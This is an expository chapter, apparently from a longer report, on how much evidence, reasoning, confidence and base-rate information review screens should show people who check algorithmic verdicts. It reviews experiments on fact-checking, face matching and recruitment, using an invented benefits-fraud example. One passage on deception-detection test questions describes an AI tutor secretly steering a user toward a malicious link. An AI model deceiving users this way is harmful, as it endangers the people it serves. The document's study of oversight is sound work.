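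No instrument measures overload directly. Researchers may ask people how demanding a task felt, often with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX, or record speed and errors. Studies of mental workload, a closely related concept, also use physical signs such as pupil size. Figliè and colleagues varied the load by changing how many pieces of information a task required, then measured accuracy, time and reported workload. They note criticism of the NASA-TLX, which was not designed for modern digital work.

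The definition can also make the theory seem better supported than it is. If a researcher recognises overload by the fall in accuracy, the claim that overload reduces accuracy is true by definition. A fair test has to set the amount of information independently of accuracy, and it needs at least three amounts because two can't show a rise followed by a fall. Slovic's experiment used four amounts, and average accuracy was flat across them. Perhaps the three handicappers who got worse had passed their thresholds and the two who improved had not, but with so few people the differences could also be due to chance. This evidence doesn't establish a number of facts that suits every reviewer.

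Overload might also look different when an algorithm has already provided an answer. Figliè and colleagues point out that people who are free to choose how they do a task can avoid its complexity, as when a shopper flips a coin between two similar pairs of headphones instead of reading a detailed comparison. A reviewer can avoid complexity even more easily by accepting the algorithm's verdict. This is consistent with Rosbach and colleagues' finding that time pressure increased an AI's influence on pathologists. An overloaded officer may therefore work quickly and often agree with the algorithm.

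### Relevance, repetition and time

The number of items on a screen says little about how much they help. The Center for the Study of Intelligence distinguishes four kinds of new information, which the benefits office can illustrate:

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| More detail about something already considered | Another year of bank statements that show the same shared account |
| Facts about something that hardly matters | The weekday on which the claimant applied |
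| A more accurate value for something that matters | A payroll record that corrects the claimant's declared earnings |
| A better understanding of what matters and how it fits together | The knowledge that close relatives sometimes share an account for innocent reasons |

According to the chapter, most of what analysts read is detail and marginal facts, which do little for accuracy but raise confidence because so much material appears to support the conclusion. Accuracy improves when analysts get corrected values or information that helps them understand the problem better. Base rates are one example of the latter, though they raise difficulties of their own.

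Repetition is a separate problem from irrelevance, and it distorts judgement in the opposite direction from simple averaging. Suppose the fact that justified a 90% probability of fraud appears twice, once in the algorithm's reasons and once in a colleague's note that copies them. The probability is still 90%, but an officer who treats the note as independent evidence will multiply the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, and conclude that the probability of fraud is almost 99%. A screen that shows where each fact came from would help her avoid this.

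Some decisions need complete information more than others. The Center for the Study of Intelligence contrasts judgements that follow agreed rules, such as whether a military division is ready for combat, with judgements that depend on the analyst's own understanding of a situation. Where the rules are sound and analysts apply them properly, accuracy depends on having complete and correct data. For example, an officer needs every relevant date to decide whether a claimant spent more than twelve weeks abroad. If she has no rule for deciding whether two changes of address suggest fraud, a longer address history may not help her much.

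For less structured judgements, the chapter recommends working like a doctor who considers several possible diagnoses and orders tests that would distinguish between them. It cites research in which medical students who stressed collecting information thoroughly, rather than forming and testing hypotheses, were significantly less accurate than average. On the benefits screen, "the claimant shares her account with a relative" is a rival explanation for the algorithm's first reason. The reviewer can use the sisters' letter to choose between the two, while the other forty pages of the file may fit both.

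Asking reviewers what information they need isn't enough to decide what to show them. In one study the chapter describes, stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities from facts such as price relative to earnings, then explained how much weight they had given each fact. In this kind of research, statistical models based on people's decisions describe those decisions more accurately than their own explanations do. Experts tend to think they use more factors than they do, and they overestimate the importance of minor ones.

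An office could use the same method by recording which facts each claim's screen contained and estimating which of them predict the officers' decisions. It could then consider removing facts that predict neither the decisions nor the true outcomes. But this could lead the office to remove rare evidence that matters. If only three claims in 1,000 include a letter like the sisters', the letter will barely affect the averages, even though it settles all three cases.

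Every additional fact also takes time to read. At six seconds each, 20 more facts add two minutes to a claim. If an officer has 34 claims left in her queue, that adds 68 minutes, so she must either find the extra time or read other things less carefully.

### What experiments with algorithms have found

Few experiments have isolated the number of case facts that people see while they review an algorithm's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, came close. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment and either displayed or hid its workings. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its estimates noticeably more closely. Displaying the workings made people worse at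 detecting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload. These results concern the effects of showing how a model calculates, so they don't establish how many facts about an apartment a person should see.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) varied how far a recruitment dashboard condensed its information. Ninety-three people, mostly students, acted as personnel officers and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. On the opening page, some saw a single percentage for each applicant's suitability, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Both groups could click through to profiles, more detailed assessments and the transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

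The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the more detailed pages.

| | Single score | Three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right applicants chosen for the first job, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.28 |
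| Right applicants chosen for the second job, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.43 |
| Seconds on the opening page, first job | 106 | 181 |
| Seconds on the opening page, second job | 63 | 106 |

The small differences in the choices could easily be due to chance. People with the single score spent less time on the opening page, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they used the deeper pages. These results don't support the advice in the paper's abstract to improve decisions by giving decision makers data that is less aggregated.

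These results also don't show that condensing information is harmless. Both groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement, and the sample was planned to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could have missed a small one. The three ratings were also the system's own assessments, so the experiment compared one condensed judgement with three, and neither group had better access to the evidence behind them.

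### Summaries with detail on demand

A summary saves time by leaving things out, and it may leave out the fact that would expose an error. This risk is greatest when the same system produces both the verdict and the summary. A system that doesn't recognise "Magister" as a degree will underrate an applicant who has one, and it may omit the degree from the summary for the same reason. The summary will then match the verdict without providing independent support for it.

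Many screens deal with this by showing a summary first and letting the reviewer open the details. That protects people only if reviewers open the right details. In the recruitment experiment, reviewers opened an average of 7.4 to 8.6 profile pages for the ten applicants, depending on the group and task, but only 1.2 to 2.8 chatbot transcripts, which were one level deeper. These reviewers were volunteers in a university computer room with up to ten minutes for each task, and an officer with 34 claims waiting may open far fewer.

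People who visited more of the detailed assessment pages tended to make more right choices, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Participants decided how much to open, so more careful people may have both opened more pages and chosen better.

The same experiment also gives a reason for doubt. Kupfer and colleagues warned a randomly chosen group that the system might make errors and told them to check its assessments. For the first job, this group visited an average of 15.2 detailed assessment pages, compared with 8.3 in the group given only basic instructions. Yet it did not choose significantly better applicants for either job. Its choices averaged 4.39 against the other group's 4.10 for the first job, and 4.39 against 4.46 for the second. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72, but two of the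 four questions behind that rating asked how thoroughly people had checked, so the higher rating partly reflects the extra effort.

The benefits office can estimate how many errors it would miss by relying on officers to click through to the documents, and how long it would take to find them. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 flagged claims, a document outside the summary shows that the algorithm is wrong. If officers open the documents in 60% of claims, without knowing which ones matter, they will find 30 of the 50 errors and miss 20. Opening the documents in the other 400 claims, at two minutes a claim, would take more than 13 hours, or 40 minutes for each additional error found.

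Better labels might work better than telling officers to open everything. If the summary showed "letter received about the shared account" next to the algorithm's note that another claim uses the same account, an officer would have a specific reason to open the letter. A person, or at least a separate process, would need to check that the labels cover evidence both for and against the algorithm's verdict.

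Chatbots also provide detail on demand, but the user asks for a fact instead of searching for it. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot based on a language model for three increasingly complex tasks. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and sped up the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool consistently made their answers more accurate. The researchers recommend combining a chatbot with a visual overview and evidence that people can verify. Their participants were interpreting factory data, not checking an algorithm's outputs. A reviewer who uses a chatbot also has to know what to ask, and an officer who hasn't considered that a claimant might have a sister is unlikely to ask about one.

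An office can test whether detail on demand works by planting cases whose errors appear only in the documents. It should record whether officers open the documents in those cases and whether they then correct the verdict. How often officers open documents overall is less useful, because an officer could open most of her files and still skip the ones where the summary is convincing but wrong.

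## Which parts of the algorithm's work should the reviewer see?

Before an algorithm gives a verdict, it may search for sources, pick out passages and write down reasons. A screen can show any of these without the others. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, built a fact-checking system that decides whether a sentence written by a chatbot is accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, illustrate its output with a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C:

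| Layer | What the system produced |
|---|---|
| Sources found | The results of two web searches, one about strawberries and one about the recommended daily amount |
| Selected evidence | Quotations from three web pages, which give 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries and an adult's daily need as 40 mg |
| Reasoning | The sentence divided into two claims, with an explanation of how the quotations support each |
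| Verdict | "Accurate" |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

A designer can also show the reviewer the system's overall accuracy, which was 87.7% in DeepMind's test. Unlike confidence, which is estimated for each sentence, this figure is the same for every sentence.

Only the first two layers contain material that the algorithm didn't write, and even there the algorithm chose what to search for and quote. The later layers give the reviewer a conclusion. They save more time when the algorithm is right, but the reviewer has to notice when it is wrong.

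### What happened when raters saw different layers

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating counted as correct. The participants in the experiments were online workers without this training, and they could do their own research on the web.

The main experiment had ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the system's help. Another saw only its search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was inaccurate. Everyone who had help was warned in the instructions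 that the system could be wrong.

The analysis concentrates on the 280 sentences about which the system was least confident, since the researchers planned to send only these to people. Raters who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. The paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3% in the caption of a chart and 67.3% in its statistical details. Only the lower figure fits the breakdown by whether the system was right:

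| What raters saw | System right | System wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper doesn't state the 45% figure, but it follows from the other two figures in that row. The system was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on 111. An average rater who saw the reasoning and verdict would therefore get about 25 more sentences right than she would working alone where the system was right, and about 18 fewer where it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, she would get about 14 more right where the system was right and 3 more where it was wrong, though the gain of 3 could easily be due to chance.

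Seeing the verdict together with the system's confidence also significantly lowered accuracy when the system was wrong. Showing the verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. All these displays helped when the system was right.

Leaving out the verdict did not by itself make raters more accurate, however. People who saw only search results scored 68.7%, about the same as those without help, and they took the longest. The debate group scored 64.9%. Neither display changed accuracy significantly, whether the system was right or wrong, so raters may have ignored both. The debate contained twice as much text as any other display, which would have made it easy to give up on. The quotations seem to have helped because the system had already found the relevant sentences in the pages, so raters only had to judge what they meant.

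Quotations can also be useful when the verdict is wrong. A system might quote the right figure for vitamin C and then misread it, and a rater who sees the quotation can correct the mistake. But if the system never finds the page that would settle the question, its quotations could be as misleading as its verdict. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified cases by whether the final verdict was right and didn't judge the intermediate steps separately, so their results don't show what happens when the evidence is misleading.

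The overall advantage of showing quotations is less certain than the harm from showing everything. The fall in accuracy when raters saw wrong reasoning and a wrong verdict had a p-value below 0.001. The comparison of quotations with no help had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a value below about 0.006. Raters did significantly better with quotations than with the debate or with the display of verdict and confidence, but not significantly better than with the other six displays.

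### Sending only uncertain cases to people

DeepMind's researchers also tested whether most sentences needed human review. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict among the rest. The system's confidence was the share of those remaining outputs that matched the verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 remaining outputs were "accurate", the verdict would be "accurate" with 75% confidence.

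When confidence was above 62%, the researchers accepted the system's verdict, and for the other 280 sentences they used the majority verdict of several human raters. This improves overall accuracy only if people do better than the system on the sentences they receive. They did, although they were less accurate than the system on the full set:

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
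|---|---|---|
| The system | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of unassisted raters | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Majority of raters with search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The 280 sentences are only about 15% of the total, so even a large improvement on them adds less than four percentage points overall. Voting also accounts for much of the gain. Individual raters with quotations were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences in this round. Assigning one such rater to each sentence would give an overall accuracy of about 89.8%, by the same arithmetic.

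Routing also affects which display works best, because it changes how often the verdict is right. Suppose that raters always had the accuracy shown in the earlier table, with 79.3% and 64.0% for quotations and 86% and 45% for the fuller display. If the system is right on a share p of the cases, the two displays give equal accuracy when:

79.3p + 64(1 − p) = 86p + 45(1 − p)

By this calculation, quotations alone do better when the system is right on less than about 74% of sentences, and adding the reasoning and verdict does better above that share. The system was right on only 60.5% of the routed sentences, which favours quotations alone. In practice, raters' accuracy would change with the difficulty of the cases, so 74% is an illustration and not a recommended threshold. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays outperformed quotations on sentences where the system was more confident.

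But that higher accuracy could be misleading if an office sent every case to people and showed them the verdict. With a system that was right 87.7% of the time, people who saw the fuller display would be right about 81% of the time under the same assumptions. This is better than the 77% with quotations, but worse than using the system alone.

### When raters improve with practice

The benefit of the quotations disappeared in a later wave of experiments. By then, many raters had practised on earlier rounds or on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the main experiment.

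Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on these sentences. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Combining the raters' majority votes on the uncertain sentences with the system's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 90.3% when raters were unassisted and 90.5% when they had the quotations.

This casts doubt on how much the quotations contributed to the earlier 91.3%. People from all the previous experiments could join that round, while the 89.3% it was compared with came from unassisted raters in the first wave, so some of the difference may reflect practice. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the results, which tends to make a threshold look better than it will on new cases.

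Practice may not have caused the change in the later wave, since more capable raters may have been more likely to return. In either case, experienced reviewers may gain little from selected quotations, and the algorithm's conclusions could still make their reviews worse. An office that tests a screen on new staff should test it again after they have used it for several months.

### Suggested answers on harder tasks

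A broader experiment found smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, long-text reading and detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and 420 online workers provided the unassisted human answers. Jain led this project too, so it isn't fully independent of the DeepMind work.

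On the main test set of 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from human raters was right 49.9% of the time. Sending the questions on which the AI had low confidence to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a difference the study was far too small to confirm. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify them.

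The researchers then took a set of questions on which the AI was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions in this set, accuracy was:

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The increase was significant when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. People did follow many bad suggestions, but they would have got most of these questions wrong anyway, and their accuracy did not fall. In the experiment with up to three candidate answers, Shi and colleagues found a large fall in accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, though their comparison was observational.

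Reviewers who are shown a second answer may give it less attention than the first. When the researchers read through the results, they found that people tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Suggestions seemed to help most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people could accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work that might have exposed it.

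Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into smaller tasks. The AI proposed an answer to each task and asked people for help where its confidence was below 80%. This worked on some questions that required several separate facts, but the tasks could omit the original question. A reviewer could then check every step of the algorithm's reasoning without noticing that it had answered the wrong question. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The system produced ten tasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method produced no correct final answers to the deception questions in the test.

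Participants could use the internet and other AI tools if they did not rely exclusively on AI, so the "unassisted" answers may have included some AI help. The results might differ for experts, particularly on the advanced science questions.

### Reasons written by a second system

A language model can write an explanation even for an algorithm whose workings it can't see. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with two common research tasks, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model made the recommendations, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. OpenAI's GPT-4 then explained how each fact about the person might have led to the recommendation. For one person, it suggested that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

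Some participants saw only the recommendation, some saw all the explanations at once, and some saw them one at a time in random order. The income task had 134 participants and the reoffending task had 150, and each person made 15 decisions. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly between the three groups in either task. With 40 to 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its results don't support adding such explanations to a screen by default.

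The method gives a reason not to expect much from these explanations. The researchers told GPT-4 to explain how the facts supported the recommendation, so it would justify wrong recommendations as well as right ones. When they asked it to make the predictions itself, it was right only 59% of the time on income and 56% on reoffending, which made it less accurate than the statistical model whose recommendations it was explaining. Its explanations were plausible, but they didn't show how that model had reached its recommendations.

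Li and colleagues next built a system that chose which explanations to show. It predicted what the person would decide alone, combined that prediction with the algorithm's recommendation to produce a target answer, and estimated which explanations would move the person towards the target. It stopped when further explanations seemed unlikely to help. The researchers report that the system raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with other ways of presenting explanations.

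That result may be useful where accuracy is the only aim, but it is a problem for review because the system steers the reviewer towards an answer it has already calculated, so her agreement provides little independent confirmation. If that answer is wrong, a more persuasive screen is also more likely to lead her into the error.

### Overall accuracy, similarity and confidence

A statement that an algorithm is 95% accurate should influence how a reviewer handles disagreements. Suppose a passport officer correctly decides 90% of the time whether two photographs show the same person, and that her errors are independent of the algorithm's. When she and an algorithm that is 95% accurate disagree, the odds that the algorithm is right are:

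(95% × 10%) ÷ (5% × 90%) = 2.1 to 1, or about 68%

If the algorithm is only 70% accurate, the same calculation gives a probability of about 21%. If she has no other reason to doubt her answer, she should usually follow the first algorithm and overrule the second.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether people respond to statements about an algorithm's accuracy. Ninety-four participants judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. They worked alone in one block and saw the algorithm's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" in the other three. Participants were told on screen that the algorithm's accuracy was 95% in one of these three blocks, 70% in another and unknown in the third. In fact, the same algorithm supplied all the verdicts and was right on about 93% of the pairs.

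Participants were significantly more accurate than without help when they read that the algorithm was 95% accurate or that its accuracy was unknown. When the stated accuracy was 70%, the improvement fell just short of significance. But the three conditions with AI help did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that hiding an algorithm's accuracy is better than stating it. The algorithm's wrong verdicts made people less accurate than they were without help. Only 14 of the pairs had a wrong verdict, so it is hard to tell whether the stated accuracy affected people's ability to reject them.

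One reason for the small effect may be that people formed their own impression of the algorithm. Its verdicts looked right to them on most pairs, even when the screen claimed an accuracy of 70%. An overall rate also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so a reviewer who knows that 7 in 100 are wrong still has to find them.

A similarity rating gives information about the particular pair of faces. The algorithm in these experiments measured the distance between two faces on a scale from 0 to 1 and called anything up to 0.40 a match. Distances of 0.05 and 0.39 therefore produced the same verdict, though the second was close to the cut-off. In another experiment with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues compared the verdict alone with the verdict plus a similarity rating. The rating slightly improved overall performance and made people more certain of their decisions, but it did not help them reject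 wrong verdicts. Two earlier studies they cite found no overall advantage from similarity ratings, though in one of them, people who saw ratings instead of verdicts had a less biased response criterion.

An algorithm can be wrong about a pair that it rates as very similar, and the rating then makes the error more convincing. A high confidence score can do the same. Confidence scores help reviewers find errors only if the algorithm tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, every confidence measure they tried was about as good as chance at distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Changing the wording or colour of such a score could not make it useful for finding errors. An office should therefore check how well confidence predicts errors on its own cases before it shows scores to reviewers or uses them to decide which cases people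 see.

### When an explanation is worth checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations let people see when an algorithm is wrong, as researchers had hoped for several years. They used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and people performed no better than when they saw only the recommendation.

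In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that an explanation's effect depends on how much effort it saves. A reviewer can do the task herself, check the algorithm's answer or accept it without checking. If checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, an explanation gives her little reason to check. In one of the tasks in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and comparing the AI's explanation with the passage took about as much effort as answering the question.

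Suppose an officer in the benefits office takes ten minutes to decide a claim from the file. An explanation that summarises the whole file and takes nine minutes to verify saves almost no time. If the screen instead points to the one letter that explains the shared account, and the officer can read it in a minute, checking is much faster than starting again. The officer must also be able to tell from the letter if the verdict is wrong, because an explanation that gives no way to detect an error only makes it quicker to agree, even if it takes just ten seconds to read.

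Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people followed wrong answers on easy mazes, but they reduced this over-reliance on harder ones. Explanations help with a large maze because people can check whether a marked route crosses a wall much faster than they can find a route themselves. Over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to understand, and it also fell when people could earn more for correct answers.

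DeepMind's raters did not respond to money in the same way. Jain and colleagues offered some of them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the system's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the system was wrong. The 80% target may have seemed out of reach on such difficult sentences. A bonus also doesn't make checking easier, and checking a paragraph of reasoning against several web pages takes far more work than tracing a route through a maze.

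The maze experiments therefore support a narrower use of explanations than early advocates hoped. Explanations can help when the task is hard but the answer is easy to verify, as when an algorithm finds two entries in a long bank statement that don't agree. Designing a helpful explanation is much harder for a judgement such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the reviewer can't confirm the prediction from the file when making the decision.

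### Displays that describe and displays that command

Aviation researchers have studied a similar choice. A status display describes the situation, such as ice on an aircraft, while a command display tells the pilot what to do about it. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display.

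Both aids helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots without one, especially if the aid gave commands. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The groups were small, but the result resembles DeepMind's finding that the displays that helped most when the system was right were also the most harmful when it was wrong.

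*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) found a related trade-off across 18 experiments. As automation did more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall, but they coped less well when the automation failed. This problem was most likely to appear when a system moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

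The distinction between status information and recommended actions doesn't exactly match the one between evidence and verdicts. Verdicts such as "inaccurate" and "match" describe something, as a status display does, and a status display can contain a conclusion that the operator can't easily check. Wrong status information also harmed the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots. Removing the recommended action therefore protects reviewers less than showing them the material behind the conclusion.

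On some review screens, a single button both accepts the algorithm's description of a case and triggers an action. On the invented benefits screen, "Likely fraud" describes the claim, but the officer who clicks "Approve" also suspends the payment. She can't record that the algorithm had good reason to flag the claim without stopping the claimant's money. If the screen had separate questions about what the documents show and what to do, she could agree that a shared account needs explaining, ask the claimant about it and keep paying the rent in the meantime.

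## Which background facts help, and which mislead?

A flag makes an officer suspicious of a claim before she opens its documents. How suspicious she should be depends on how often flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, and the screen in the invented example doesn't show this figure.

### How often a flag is right

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 claims are. The algorithm flags 18 of these 20, and also flags 98 of the 980 honest claims. The same facts look quite different as percentages and as counts:

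| | As percentages | As counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are fraudulent | 2% | 20 of 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims that the algorithm flags | 90% | 18 of 20 |
| Honest claims that the algorithm flags | 10% | 98 of 980 |
| Flags that are right | (90% × 2%) ÷ (90% × 2% + 10% × 98%) = about 16% | 18 ÷ (18 + 98) = about 16% |

How often an algorithm's fraud flags are right depends partly on how common fraud is. If an algorithm catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims, and 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, it will flag 18 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones, so most of its flags will be wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, it would flag 180 fraudulent claims and 80 honest ones, and 69% of its flags would be right.

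The flag is still useful for deciding which claims to look at. It raises the probability of fraud from 2% to about 16%, and only 2 of the 884 unflagged claims are fraudulent. But a 16% chance of fraud is a poor reason to stop somebody's rent money.

People often answer 90% when asked how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, note that even doctors make this mistake with medical tests, confusing the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positive results that come from ill people. Psychologists call this base rate neglect, the tendency to give base rates too little weight.

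This mistake can change the officer's decision. Suppose she finds a letter of a kind that is five times as common in honest claims as in fraudulent ones. If she believes that 90% of flagged claims are fraudulent, the letter reduces the odds of fraud from 9:1 to 9:5, a probability of 64%, and she may still suspend the payment. If she knows that 18 of 116 flagged claims are fraudulent, the letter reduces the probability from about 16% to about 4%.

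The officer's score of 87 could be a probability, meaning that 87 of every 100 claims with that score would be fraudulent. The score would then already include the base rate, so the officer shouldn't discount it again because fraud is rare. But many scores only rank claims from less to more suspicious. An office can find out which kind it has by checking what share of the claims with each score proved fraudulent.

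### Percentages or counts

More people find the right answer when a problem gives counts instead of probabilities, though most still fail. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with probabilities and 24% with counts. Medical students gained more in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, where their average success rate across four tasks was 7% with probabilities and 45% with counts.

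A tree diagram, which divides the whole group into branches, helps further. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports these shares of correct answers:

| | Text only | Tree diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 6% | 22% |
| Counts | 42% | 60% |

People were also fastest with the tree of counts, taking a median of just under three minutes, compared with more than four and a half minutes for either text version.

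Asking staff which format they prefer may not identify the better one. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly when they were shown as percentages, compared with almost 30% when they were shown as counts. Yet people rated the two versions about equally useful.

Researchers disagree about why counts work. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the two main accounts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that the mind handles counts better than probabilities because people learned about the world by meeting events one at a time. Counts also need less arithmetic. The rival "nested sets" account holds that counts help because they show which group is part of which. For example, the 18 flagged frauds are among the 20 frauds, which are among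 the 1,000 claims. If that is right, any display that makes these relationships clear should help, whether or not it uses counts.

The tree diagrams partly support the second account, since they improved answers even with probabilities. But people still did much better with counts when both formats had a tree, so a diagram doesn't fully replace counts. Fenwick and colleagues argue that the dispute has distracted from other causes of success. Training improves performance with either format, and people who are good with numbers do better. Weber and colleagues found that counts often fail partly because many participants turned them back into probabilities before calculating.

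An office can avoid much of this difficulty by calculating the figure itself and printing "18 of the last 116 flagged claims were fraudulent" beside the flag. However, the experiments tested whether people could work out a number, not whether they then made better decisions about individual cases. The printed figure, like the answers to seeded cases, has to come from a source independent of the algorithm.

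It also matters which group the figure describes. Suppose 20 of the 116 flagged claims scored above 95 and 12 of those were fraudulent, while only 6 of the other 96 were. The overall figure of 16% would be far too low for the first group, where 60% of flags are right, and too high for the second, where about 6% are. An officer who relied on the overall figure might clear a high-scoring claim that deserved a thorough check.

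### When the algorithm has learned the wrong base rate

An algorithm can itself overstate how common something is if its training sample contains too many examples of it. To study what happens when people work with such an algorithm, Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease. They told participants in the instructions that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. The ten symptoms on the screen didn't clearly point to any one disease.

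Each participant used two AI tools, each on 60 patients. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on a set in which about 90% of cases were dengue. Participants judged each patient before and after seeing the tool's advice. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each tool so that participants would see the same accuracy from both.

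| | Balanced tool | Unbalanced tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

Participants were better at keeping their own correct answers when the unbalanced tool was wrong, but they rarely accepted its help when it was right. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the repeated dengue diagnoses and stopped trusting the tool.

Even so, the tool's advice influenced participants. In the paper's statistical model, advice from the balanced tool reduced the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the unbalanced tool raised them by about 58%. With the unbalanced tool, participants also became more likely to choose dengue as the trials went on, even in the judgements they made before seeing the advice. The advice a reviewer saw on earlier cases may therefore influence her first judgement on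 a new one.

The paper explains this as the algorithm's bias and the participants' base rate neglect reinforcing each other, but the evidence for that explanation is limited. The cases selected for the unbalanced tool also included more dengue, so participants may partly have been learning from the cases they saw. The researchers acknowledge that anchoring could explain some of the pattern, and they added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plans. Both tools were wrong half the time, which would make most people wary.

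The paper also understates how badly people used the base rates. It concludes that participants mostly took dengue's rarity into account before they received advice, because they chose dengue less often than a cold. But they still chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 they chose a cold, after reading that Europe had reported six local cases. Stating a base rate in words evidently didn't ensure that people used it.

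### What radiologists gained from patient histories

Background facts can describe a whole group of cases, as a base rate does, or the particular case. The most valuable facts about a particular case are relevant ones that the algorithm doesn't have. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much such facts helped 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays.

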